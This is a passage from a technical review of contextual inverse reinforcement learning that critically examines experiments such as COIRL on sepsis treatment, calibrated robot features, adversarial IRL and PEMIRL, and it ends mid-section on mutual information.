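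A further experiment allowed only one step per context and compared the two versions of mirror descent with evolution strategies. The true matrix was restricted to the simplex this time, so it had no negative entries, and about 87% of its weight was on avoiding collisions. No context rewarded a collision or leaving the road, so the test was milder. When the learner saw exact feature expectations, exponential weights learned fastest, as the theory predicts, followed by evolution strategies and then projected subgradient descent. Trajectories of 40 steps worked nearly as well. In both cases the learned policies achieved a high value on the unseen contexts but sometimes chose different actions from the expert, since several policies can be equally good.

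These results are solid evidence that the algorithms can interpolate between contexts. The training and test contexts came from the same uniform distribution over the simplex, with no region held out. Belogolovsky and colleagues also made the true mapping linear and gave the learner the correct features and dynamics, so the tests measure how efficiently the algorithms recover a matrix known to exist, not whether real priorities are linear in a context. The researchers did not train only on contexts near the bus and the ambulance and then test on a mixture of the two or on the third corner, although the same simulator would have allowed it.

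Based on the driving results, Belogolovsky and colleagues used only projected subgradient descent in their later experiments on treating sepsis, a life-threatening infection. The ellipsoid method needs an expert who is constantly present, evolution strategies evaluate the loss too often for a large MDP, and exponential weights can't represent negative weights.

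## Patient traits as context in sepsis treatment

In the driving tests, Belogolovsky and colleagues wrote the true reward mapping themselves. They next applied COIRL to hospital records of sepsis treatment, where nobody knows the physicians' priorities or whether those priorities depend linearly on context. Intensive-care teams treat sepsis through a long series of dose decisions, and the context was a list of patient traits such as age. One reason to expect such traits to matter is that a review of surgical patients, cited in the paper, found that the blood pressure below which organs are at risk of injury differs between groups of patients.

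### A simulator built from hospital records

The first step was to build a simulator from the records of 5,366 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Each record contains eight static measurements, which became the context, and 41 that change over time. A clustering algorithm grouped the changing measurements into states, and each state's features are the averages of its cluster. The 25 actions are combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The transition probabilities come from how often patients moved from one cluster to another after each treatment. An extra feature is 0.5 if the patient survives for 90 days and −0.5 if the patient dies.

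Belogolovsky and colleagues wanted a "true" mapping with some connection to medicine, so they ran the ellipsoid algorithm on the recorded treatments and used its output as W*. The simulated expert then planned optimally for W*. The physicians' choices therefore shaped the reward but didn't serve as demonstrations, and the linear mapping was again correct by construction.

The patients were also unusual because all of them had received both vasopressors and fluids. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised an earlier study for using this same group, arguing that some of the hardest decisions in medicine are about whether to start a treatment at all.

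In the simulator, COIRL reached nearly the expert's value while often choosing different actions. Its value on held-out contexts fell by less than 0.5% when it was trained on one 40-step trajectory per patient instead of the expert's exact feature expectations.

A second experiment fixed the number of training patients and compared COIRL with behavioural cloning on 300 held-out contexts. The cloning network received the patient's context, the state's features and a compressed description of the state's transition probabilities. With few training patients, COIRL performed about as well on new patients as on its training patients. Cloning copied almost every action for its training patients but did poorly on new ones, and it needed far more data to close the gap.

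Belogolovsky and colleagues repeated the comparison with a non-linear true mapping from patient traits to reward weights, in which patients above a certain age had one set of weights and everyone else had another. They replaced the matrix W with a small neural network. The pattern was the same with up to 4,000 training patients.

Their explanation is that rewards change smoothly with the context while the best action can switch abruptly, which makes a policy harder to learn than a reward. That fits the linear case, but in the non-linear case the reward also jumps at the age threshold, and COIRL still did better. A simpler explanation for both cases is that COIRL planned with the simulator's true transition probabilities, as the expert did, while cloning had to learn the results of planning from examples. The age threshold was also an easy test of generalisation, since there were only two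 rewards to learn and the training data could cover both age groups.

### Predicting physicians' doses

The real-data experiment used 14,591 patients, each with more than 40 hours of records in four-hour steps. Belogolovsky and colleagues trained on 60% of them, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%, or about 2,900 patients. The context had seven entries:

- age, gender and weight
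- the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness
- the Elixhauser score, which counts other illnesses
- whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start
- whether the patient had been readmitted to hospital.

The learner chose only the vasopressor dose, from five bins. A clustering algorithm built 5,000 states from five measurements: mean blood pressure, diastolic blood pressure, the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure), fluids given, and running fluid balance. Belogolovsky and colleagues estimated separate transition probabilities for five groups of similar patients.

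The true reward is unknown here, so a policy's value can't be computed. The evaluation instead uses action matching, the share of decisions in which the learned policy picks the same dose bin as the physician. On held-out patients, non-linear COIRL, which used a neural network, matched 83.74% of the doses, compared with 73.12% for behavioural cloning and 45.17% for linear COIRL.

The linear mapping did worst, even though it is the one with convergence guarantees. COIRL's convergence proofs require a convex loss, and the loss is no longer convex when a deep network, which did best here, replaces the matrix. The guarantees didn't really cover the linear mapping here either, since they assume an optimal expert and known dynamics.

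The result is only weak evidence that physicians' priorities aren't linear in these traits. The linear model's score varied by about 7 points between training runs, compared with 1 point for the network, which suggests that its optimisation may have gone badly. The linear model is also far smaller. Its matrix has about 35,000 entries, while the network's layer sizes imply roughly 350 million weights, about 100 times as many as the cloning network has.

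### Do physicians personalise treatment?

Belogolovsky and colleagues concluded from the 83.74% that physicians do tailor treatment to the patient's context. They based this on a comparison with *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019), which predicted vasopressor doses for 17,898 sepsis patients without a separate context. Its IRL method matched 79% of doses, and the imitation network that supplied the method's starting policy matched 80%.

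This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, however. The 46 features that Lee and colleagues used to describe each patient's state include all seven of COIRL's context variables, so their policies could depend on age or weight too. The two studies also used different patients and different states, and the gap between their results is small relative to the margins of error (79 ± 5 and 80 ± 2, against 83.74 ± 1.02). The cloning network that scored 73.12% also received the seven traits. A proper test would run COIRL with the same states and dynamics but a single reward for all patients, and Belogolovsky and colleagues don't report one.

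The score also needs a baseline, because physicians usually give no vasopressor. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that they avoid these drugs about 85% of the time, and *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) also found that zero was the most common dose. If the 85% rate held for COIRL's test patients, a rule that always predicts "no vasopressor" would beat every method in the experiment. Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025) warn in *MIMIC-Sepsis* that a model that always predicts the most common outcome can be highly accurate without being able to tell patients apart.

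The zero dose may have been less common in COIRL's data, which left out short stays. The cloning result suggests this, since a network trained to predict doses should at least learn to guess the most common one, and this network reached only 73%. But it may have trained badly. Belogolovsky and colleagues don't report how often each dose occurred, so it's unclear how much of the 83.74% depends on information about the patient.

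Even a score well above the baseline would be weak evidence that the learned reward captures a medical goal. COIRL's reward in this experiment is the sum of a weight for the current state and a weight for the chosen dose, both of which depend on the patient's traits. The network could therefore learn to reward the dose that similar patients usually get. If the weight on "no vasopressor" is large enough, never giving the drug is optimal in every state, whatever happens to the patient's blood pressure. A policy that maximizes such a reward could match many of the clinicians' actions without pursuing any medical goal, and it would choose the same dose even if the drug's effects changed. The discount factor of 0.7 makes this more likely, because an outcome one day ahead counts for only 12% of an immediate one.

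In the earlier simulator experiment, cloning matched more of the expert's actions on the training patients, but COIRL collected more value, so better action matching does not guarantee higher value. Inspecting the learned reward can partly address this problem. Lee and colleagues plotted theirs and found that it penalised withholding vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, a fast heart rate or few platelets, which clinical experts considered sensible. A similar plot for COIRL could show whether the rewarded blood pressure changes with age. Such a change would be much more direct evidence of personalised goals.

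The experiment tests how well COIRL generalises by interpolation, because the held-out patients come from the same records as the training patients. Some of them probably combine the seven traits in ways that no training patient did, but a single average doesn't show how COIRL performed on those patients. A harder test could train on younger patients and test on the oldest, since 19% of the 35,239 sepsis patients in Huang and colleagues' group were over 80. Another could use data from different hospitals, as Komorowski and colleagues did when they tested their own treatment model on a second, multi-hospital database.

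### What the physician saw and the record omits

Traits might also help to predict doses by filling gaps in COIRL's states, which contain only five measurements. A low coma score or a ventilator at admission indicates a sicker patient. Physicians may be pursuing the same goal for everyone and giving sicker patients more drugs, in which case a contextual reward would still predict their doses better than a fixed one.

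Adding patient information to the state would help only if that information was recorded. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says a core problem for the field is that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the record only partly captures. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

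Benac and colleagues turn the problem around and ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' actions to look optimal. Their method first fits one reward r̄ to all patients using only the recorded state x. It then freezes r̄ and gives each patient a set of adjustments z:

r(z, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) z(k, a).

The points μₖ are spread over the recorded states, and κ is close to 1 near μₖ and close to 0 far from it, so each adjustment makes one action more or less attractive in one region of the state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, and their total size measures the missing information.

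They checked the measure in simulated navigation tasks where the expert turned left or right depending on a hidden variable. Ordinary IRL matched 99.9% of actions away from the turning point but only 67.9% at it. The adjustments averaged 1.2 in size with one hidden choice and 2.7 with two independent ones, so the measure grew with the amount of hidden information.

The intensive-care test used 1,684 stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure, from the newer MIMIC-IV database. Every hour the clinician gave a vasopressor, a dose of fluids, both or neither. Benac and colleagues hid different parts of the record from the learner:

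| Recorded information available | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.79% | 90.21% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.24% | 90.66% | 13.56 |
| All 14 clinical variables and time | 63.22% | 89.41% | 5.63 |

The adjustments shrink by more than half when the learner is given the whole record, but they remain far from zero, as expected if clinicians also rely on what they see at the bedside.

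The rise from 63.22% to 89.41% reflects a closer fit, not better prediction, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to the same actions it then tries to match. With 30 points and four actions, it has 120 adjustments per stay, while the average stay has about 60 hourly decisions. The penalty limits overfitting, but the score still doesn't measure performance on new patients. The method also assumes that clinicians act almost optimally, so it treats their mistakes and personal habits as missing information too.

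For COIRL, missing information is most harmful when it is correlated with a recorded trait. Suppose older patients more often ask for less aggressive care and the record doesn't mention it. A mapping from age to reward would then treat old age itself as a reason to withhold drugs. The mapping could fail at another hospital where older patients have different wishes, but testing on a random split of one set of records can't detect this, because the mapping would still predict well for new patients at the same hospital.

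### Where the 2021 result stands

More recent work gives further reasons to doubt that COIRL's score reflects personalised goals. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) also infers intentions from sepsis treatment, but to find patients who receive different care. Differences in care between groups may be unjustified, and a contextual reward can't distinguish bias from good personalised medicine. If physicians undertreat women, for example, COIRL will learn a reward under which undertreating women is optimal.

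*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) relies less on physicians' actions and uses written clinical narratives to learn which courses of treatment are preferable. The paper notes that comparing trajectories allows a learner to use imperfect data. This weakens the assumption that physicians acted optimally, although the result depends on what the narratives mention.

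COIRL's 83.74% therefore applies only to predicting doses for similar patients. It is still unknown whether physicians' goals vary with the seven traits, or whether the learned mapping would work for patients unlike those in the training data.

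## Context that changes how much a feature matters to people

The sepsis records don't make clear whether a patient's traits change what physicians want or only how much a given sign matters to a fixed goal. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) models the reward the second way. In its example, a kitchen robot may pass over a stove that is off but should keep its distance from a hot one. The person values safety equally in both cases. Heat changes only the salience of one feature, meaning how much distance from the stove matters for safety. If people's priorities work this way, a robot can learn the effect of heat once and reuse it for people who trade safety against speed differently.

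### Fixed weights on changing features

The reward in a state s is a weighted sum,

R(s) = Σᵢ θᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s).

Here φᵢ is a base feature between 0 and 1, such as distance from the stove. The calibrated feature φ′ᵢ is a small neural network that takes the base feature and the whole state and returns a new number between 0 and 1. The weights θ express the person's preferences and don't depend on the context. Nobody labels the context. The stove's heat is one of 23 numbers in the state, and the network has to learn that it changes how much stove distance matters, while most of the other numbers don't.

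The alternative is to keep the features fixed and let the context change the weights, R(s) = w(c) · φ(s), as COIRL's linear mapping does. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* describes a pipeline of this kind, in which a module converts the robot's surroundings and stored user feedback into a new preference vector for a pretrained policy.

If context only scales a feature, the two forms are equivalent for any one person. Let h be the stove's heat and d the distance from it, both between 0 and 1, and suppose the scaled feature is φ′ = 1 − h(1 − d). With weight θ, it adds θ(1 − h) + θhd to the reward. The first term doesn't depend on distance, so at a given heat the robot acts as if its weight on plain distance were θh. Demonstrations at a fixed heat therefore can't show whether heat makes distance more salient or makes the person care more about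 distance.

The two forms come apart when context changes the feature's shape. For the simulated users in *Context Matters*, the calibrated distance from a stove that is on is

φ′(d, h) = (d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3,

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. When the stove is off, φ′ is 1 everywhere. Now take a made-up choice between three routes at distances 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with speeds 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The person puts weight 1 on calibrated distance and 0.5 on speed. The table gives each route's calibrated distance, followed by its reward.

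| Stove | Close route | Middle route | Far route | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1; 1.50 | 1; 1.35 | 1; 1.20 | close |
| Warm (h = 0.2) | 0.24; 0.74 | 1; 1.35 | 1; 1.20 | middle |
| Full heat (h = 1) | 0; 0.50 | 0; 0.35 | 1; 1.20 | far |

A context-dependent weight on plain distance can match the first and last rows, because a weight of 0 favours the close route and a weight of 1 favours the far one. But the middle route is halfway between the other two in both distance and speed, so its reward is always the average of theirs. No pair of weights can therefore make it the unique best. Adding squared distance as a feature would make this possible.

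The calibrated form also separates heat's effect on the feature, which a new user may share with the old one, from the weights, which may differ. Someone who puts weight 3 on speed takes the close route at all three heats. If heat affects the feature in the same way for both users, the robot needs to learn only the new weight to serve this person.

### Questions about one feature at a time

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use contextual feature queries because asking users which of two states they liked better overall would mix the effect of context with the weights θ. In a contextual feature query, the user sees two states and picks the one in which the robot better respects a single named feature. If the feature is laptop distance, for example, the user may pick a state with an empty mug over one with a full mug dangerously close to the laptop. The user can also call the states equal, as they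 naturally would for two positions near a cold stove. The network learns from these answers where a feature should stop mattering.

Training treats each answer as a noisy comparison of the calibrated values:

P(user picks s₁ over s₂) = exp(φ′(s₁)) / (exp(φ′(s₁)) + exp(φ′(s₂))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same exponential form as maximum-entropy IRL but with only two options. Training adjusts each feature's network to maximize the probability of the user's answers. An answer of "equal" has a target probability of one half and counts ten times as much as the others. After training, the networks stay frozen. The robot then asks a new user ordinary preference questions and fits only the weights θ. With three features, there are only three weights to fit, so a few answers can narrow them down considerably.

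Comparisons show which of two values is higher more readily than how far apart they are, but the robot needs the size of the gap when it trades one feature against another. Suppose training gave the close route past the warm stove a value of 0.9 instead of 0.24. Every comparison in the table would still come out in the right order, but the close route's reward would rise to 1.40 and beat the middle route's 1.35. Inconsistent answers can reveal the size of the gap, as an expert's mistakes do in maximum-entropy IRL, but the simulated users are rarely inconsistent. When two values differ by 0.2, they pick the higher one about 98% of the time. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues say that some of the learned features remain numerically inaccurate partly because comparisons are ordinal.

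### Tests with simulated users

In the three environments, the simulated robot arm carries a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness past a stove. Each environment has three features and two contextual quantities, the stove's heat and the object's varying property. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues drew 10,000 random states per environment, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. They gave each simulated user a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each feature, which allows 125 kinds of user, and held out ten of these as new users.

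The baselines learn context effects implicitly. JointPref, adapted from an earlier multi-task method, trains one shared representation on the overall preferences of 10, 25 or 50 users. SinglePref does the same with a single user who weights all features equally. Every method first received 100 comparisons when context affected one feature, or 300 when it affected all three, and then a few answers from each new user. The score is the percentage of test pairs that the learned reward ranks correctly, so guessing gives 50%. In the table, "best baseline" means the variant that did best in that row.

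| Environment and features affected by context | Calibrated, 5 answers | Best baseline, 5 answers | Calibrated, 10 answers | Best baseline, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Utensil, pointing at the person only | 80.2% | 74.3% | 82.5% | 77.2% |

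Calibrated features outperformed the baselines in all twelve set-ups, by 4 to 15 percentage points after five answers. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. That ratio excludes the 100 or 300 comparisons made in advance, so the overall saving in queries grows with the number of users who share the features.

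As in COIRL's driving tests, the true rewards have the form the method assumes, and the method receives the correct base features. When context affected only one feature, the method was also given which one, and it left the other two in their correct form. The baselines had to infer this from overall preferences, and JointPref had two comparisons per user when 100 comparisons were split among 50 training users. The results therefore measure how much data the correct structure saves, but they don't test whether people's priorities have that structure.

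The test of unseen contexts measures only interpolation, because heat, weight, fullness and sharpness ranged from 0 to 1 in both the training and test states. The ten new users weighted the features in unfamiliar ways, but their contexts were not new. Each user also supplied their own answers, so testing on them measures few-shot transfer between people.

Separately trained features look well suited to handling new combinations of contexts, but the experiments don't test this because the random training states already contained all such combinations. A test could teach stove distance with an empty cup and laptop distance with a cold stove, then use a full cup near a hot stove. Extrapolation isn't well defined here. The formula for φ′ gives a stove at twice the maximum heat the same values as one barely switched on, so the simulated user has no sensible preference to recover.

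The learned features also failed at one end of the training range. They still mattered when the stove was off or the cup was empty, which is the case that motivates the method. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, which missed important regions. For the stove, a more specific explanation is that the simulated user's preferences jump at a heat of exactly 0. A position directly above the stove scores 1 when it is off and about 0 at the slightest heat. The heat values came from a continuous range, so the training data included many states with the stove barely on but almost none with it off.

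### What twelve people taught the robot

In the user study, 12 participants aged 22 to 65 each answered 100 contextual feature queries about a utensil's distance from a person and 100 about its distance from a stove. For each feature, they then inspected four unlabelled models: the plain feature and calibrated versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated each model from 4 to 28 on how well it captured their preferences.

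The average rating rose from 12.3 for the plain feature to 19.4 with 25 answers, 22.3 with 50 and 22.7 with 100. All three calibrated versions beat the plain feature by a statistically significant margin. Using 50 answers also beat using 25, but going from 50 to 100 made no significant difference. People can evidently answer these questions, and a few minutes of answers teach the robot something they recognise as their own preference. But apart from the calibrated versions, participants rated only the plain feature, which ignores context, and not JointPref.

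The study didn't test unseen contexts. To make the models easy to display, the researchers used a few fixed levels of heat and sharpness, and the same levels appeared in the queries and in the inspection. Only the arm positions could be new. The fixed levels probably also explain why the problem with the cold stove disappeared, since participants now saw "off" as one of the levels.

In their written descriptions, participants differed in how they thought context should change a feature. For distance from a person, six of the 12 wanted sharper utensils kept further away and gave no further detail. The other six described five variants, such as a personal safety zone that no utensil may enter. For the stove, seven shared a general preference and five had their own versions. One of the five wanted the robot's hand kept outside a fixed circle around the stove and did not mention any effect of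 heat. The simulated users shared the same calibrated features and differed only in their weights θ, whereas these participants differed in the calibrated features themselves. A robot that reused one participant's features for another would therefore often start from the wrong curve.

The study also never asked participants to trade one feature off against another, so it did not directly test the claim that preferences stay fixed while salience changes. That claim is an assumption of the model, with some support from cognitive science.

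### Switching features, objectives and norms

A cruder way to model salience is to switch features on and off. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) studies prediction problems where the features worth relying on differ by context, and asks experts to mark the right features for a small part of the training data. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken corrections to decide which features count, and demonstrations to decide how much each one counts. A language model adds missing features, masks irrelevant ones and broadens narrow ones. For example, when told to keep coffee away from a laptop, the model can extend the feature to all electronics. The feature then covers objects that nobody demonstrated, based on the language model's background knowledge instead of a trend in the data.

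Context can also reorder a person's objectives. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give each context a lexicographic ordering: the planner maximises the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. In their example, a car ranks travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in town, and smooth surfaces first in a construction zone. Such orderings are easy for a person to state, but they allow no compromise, because the smallest gain in the first objective outweighs any loss in the others. In the stove example, the planner always takes the far route if plain distance ranks first and the close route if speed does.

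The planner computes a policy for each context and uses the one that matches the context of each state. Two policies can send the robot back and forth across the boundary between their contexts forever, so the algorithm looks for states from which the robot can't reach the goal and replans, starting with the lowest-priority context involved. Unlike in a contextual MDP, the context can change as the robot moves.

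The learning problem is narrower than in IRL. The orderings and reward functions are given, and Rustagi and colleagues use ten expert trajectories to infer only which context each state belongs to. They check which context's policy agrees with the expert's action in a state, and break ties in favour of the higher-priority context. With the correct assignment of contexts, the agent reached its goal in every trial. With the learned assignment, it succeeded in 97.2% of trials in an underwater sampling task, 96.4% in a warehouse task and 62.8% in a taxi task, where wrongly assigned contexts caused failures. Some states were missing from the demonstrations, but all the contexts were known in advance, so these experiments test none of the three kinds of unseen context. In *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2026), a team of robots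 has to find out which context it is in by taking joint measurements at landmarks, but the possible contexts and their orderings are again given.

An older approach, from 2020, learns the rewards as well. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, assign a separate reward Rₖ to each social norm and another to the task itself. A neural network turns the state and context into activation scores aₖ that add up to 1, and the total reward is

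R(s, c) = Σₖ aₖ(s, c) Rₖ(s).

Context changes the weights on whole rewards rather than on single features. The learner fits the scores and the rewards together by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations.

The main benefit of Guo and colleagues' method is speed. In one test, a robot waiter crosses a 15-by-15 grid, serving guests who want something and avoiding those who don't. Each extra guest multiplies the number of contexts but adds only one reward. The method's running time per iteration grew linearly with the number of guests, but exponentially for three standard IRL methods that put the context into the state. In a harder task, a supply car follows a marathon runner past five supply points and should stop only where the runner rests. After 500 demonstrations, the method had learned when to help and seldom got in the way. Bayesian IRL, the only competitor fast enough to run, was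 worse at helping. Both tests measure interpolation, because the same random process generated the guests' and runners' needs in training and testing.

### Reading the strength of a preference from response times

People usually answer faster when one option is much better than the other, so response times give some information about the strength of a preference that the choice alone does not. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times to predict the choices of new people. Its transformer takes a few of a person's choices as input and predicts the next one without retraining. Each person has their own reward weights θ, which the network must infer, so the person acts as a latent context.

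Let x be the difference between two options' features, and let z be +1 or −1 depending on the choice. The simplified transformer in the theory averages zx over the person's choices and multiplies the result by one learned matrix to estimate θ. With many choices, that average approaches E[tanh(x · θ/2) x]. The tanh function flattens out, so doubling a preference that is already strong barely changes the average. No single matrix can undo this for everyone, and predictions for some people stay biased however many choices they make. In a standard model of decision times, where noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, the response time t supplies what is missing:

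x · θ = ½ E[z] / E[t].

The ratio is linear in θ, so one matrix works for every θ, including values far from those in training.

Sun and colleagues' proof that adaptation from choices alone is impossible covers only the simplified transformer. If people follow the assumed choice model, ordinary logistic regression recovers θ from enough varied choices. Response times are better seen as a way to make inferring θ easier for a network that must do it in one pass.

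In a synthetic test, the models were trained on people from two clusters of weights and tested on people from a third, separate cluster. This comes closer to extrapolation than any other experiment in this section. Without response times, the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model trained for this task, fell from 92.5% on familiar kinds of people to 69.4% on the new kind. With response times, it fell only from 90.5% to 87.5%. The simplified transformer showed the same pattern, although response times lowered its accuracy on familiar kinds of people by about 6 percentage points.

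The real data came from 42 participants who chose between pairs of foods, and Sun and colleagues held out a small group as a new type of person. Given 16 choices, GPT-2 predicted 63.1% of the new group's decisions without response times and 70.5% with them. With only four choices, the gain shrank to about 2 percentage points. The held-out people came from the same pool of participants as the rest, so this tests interpolation between people, although the paper calls it out-of-distribution. The theory also averages response times over many people with identical weights. Such people may be hard to find, because the 12 participants in the robot study described six different preferences about a single utensil's distance from a person.

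## Inferring a hidden context from one demonstration

Sun and colleagues' network inferred a person's hidden reward weights from a few choices. Yu and colleagues did something similar for behaviour that takes many steps, using a method called Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning (PEMIRL). Given one demonstration of a new task, such as a robot arm pushing a mug to a new spot, PEMIRL infers a context and returns a reward for that task. It learns from demonstrations of many related tasks (meta-training) and then adapts to a task that wasn't in the training set (meta-testing). The training demonstrations are unlabelled, so the learner isn't told which task each one shows or which of them show the same task.

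PEMIRL extends adversarial IRL (AIRL), which learns a single reward (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Many of PEMIRL's strengths and several of its limits come from AIRL.

### Adversarial IRL

Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method solves the MDP at every gradient step, which is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics. AIRL instead trains a policy alongside the reward and uses the policy's trajectories, or rollouts, as samples of the behaviour the current reward would produce.

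The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, where a generator produces fake samples and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. In AIRL the policy π is the generator, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ).

The learner already has π, so it only has to fit the function f. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so this is the maximum-entropy problem with f as the reward.

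Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 80% of the time and the current policy does so 50% of the time. If both reach the junction equally often, the best discriminator has exp f equal to 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. The policy's reward is then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for turning left and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for turning right, so it learns to turn left more often. Once it turns left 80% of the time, both rewards are zero and D is ½ for either action.

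The discriminator in an older method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), doesn't have this form. When training succeeds, it outputs ½ everywhere, so it is useless as a reward. AIRL's discriminator also ends at ½, but f still equals log 0.8 for left and log 0.2 for right. Fu and colleagues also tried an earlier proposal in which the discriminator classifies whole trajectories. That version overfitted easily and worked only on the simplest of their four benchmark tasks, so AIRL's discriminator classifies single steps.

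Training may still not reach the optimum, as Gleave and Toyer point out for AIRL. The general approach has nevertheless spread widely, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes several methods that train language models and their reward models together in a similar way.

### Keeping the dynamics out of the reward

In the junction example, f became the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Under the maximum-entropy model, this is the action's advantage, or how good the action is compared with the overall value of the state. The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, but it mostly encodes what the expert did there.

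In a maze where a barrier blocks the right-hand side, the expert always reaches the goal by the left. The advantage assigns a low reward to every step towards the right. If the barrier moves so that only the right-hand side is open, a new policy trained on this reward still receives a penalty for taking the only route to the goal. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics.

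Their remedy is to split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term with a learned potential h:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The potential h can capture the value of being close to the goal, which depends on where the barrier is, so that g can represent the goal itself. Fu and colleagues proved that at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics are deterministic and "decomposable".

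Decomposability is about which states the learner can compare. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both in one step, and an MDP is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid, coloured like a chessboard, where every action moves to an adjacent square. White squares lead only to black ones and black squares only to white ones, so no chain connects the two colours. Raising the reward of all white squares relative to all black ones would therefore not change the expert's behaviour. Adding an action that stays in place fixes the problem. Fu and colleagues say that their own test environments meet the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not establish whether standard simulated-robot tasks do.

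When outcomes are random, two actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities and have different advantages, and no function of s and s′ alone can represent both. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the split as only approximate when dynamics are stochastic or the reward may depend on the action. It adds that economic applications rarely meet the assumptions, because what people value usually depends on the action itself.

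When the assumptions hold, the split makes a large difference. Fu and colleagues generated random MDPs with 16 states, in which one state gave a reward of 1. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered this reward. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage. A policy trained on this advantage under new transition probabilities was only slightly better than random.

They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward and −58.8 for one copied with GAIL. PEMIRL also used the disabled ant and a maze with a moved barrier as its main tests.

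### Adding a context to all three parts

PEMIRL makes the reward and the policy depend on a context m, which is a short list of numbers, and adds a network to infer it:

- The inference model q(m | τ) takes a trajectory τ and returns a probability distribution over contexts.
- The reward f(s, a, m) scores actions in the task that m represents.
- The policy π(a | s, m) acts in that task.

In the experiments, f is split as in AIRL, with both parts depending on m: f = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m). Yu and colleagues let only the reward vary between tasks. The learner isn't given the task distribution or a model of the dynamics, but it can run its policy in the environment as often as needed.

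Simply adding m to AIRL may not work, because a reward that ignores m can explain the demonstrations. If half of them show the ant running forwards and half show it running backwards, a reward for speed in either direction explains them all. A policy trained on this reward runs forwards about half the time and backwards the other half, so its rollouts match the demonstrations overall. But the reward is the same for every m, so a new demonstration of running backwards doesn't change it.

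A conference reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper doubted that this would happen. The reviewer argued that the discriminator also receives m and could use it to detect a policy that ignored m, which would push the policy to use m too. This argument works only if m contains information about the task. Since nobody labels the tasks, the meaning of m depends entirely on q. If q returns the same distribution for every demonstration, each value of m comes with the same mixture of forward and backward runs, and m doesn't help the discriminator.

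*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) addressed this problem earlier in imitation learning. In one test, an agent moved around a plane, and the demonstrations mixed three kinds of circular path. GAIL learned an average policy that produced circles but didn't separate the three kinds. InfoGAIL gave the policy a hidden code and trained it so that another network could recover the code from its behavior. Each code then produced one kind of circle, though the pairing was arbitrary. InfoGAIL learns only a policy and assumes that the distribution of codes is known in advance. PEMIRL uses the same idea to learn a reward and drops this assumption.

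### How much a trajectory reveals about its context

Mutual information measures how much one learns about m by seeing a trajectory:

I(m; τ) = E[ log p(m | τ) − log p(m) ].

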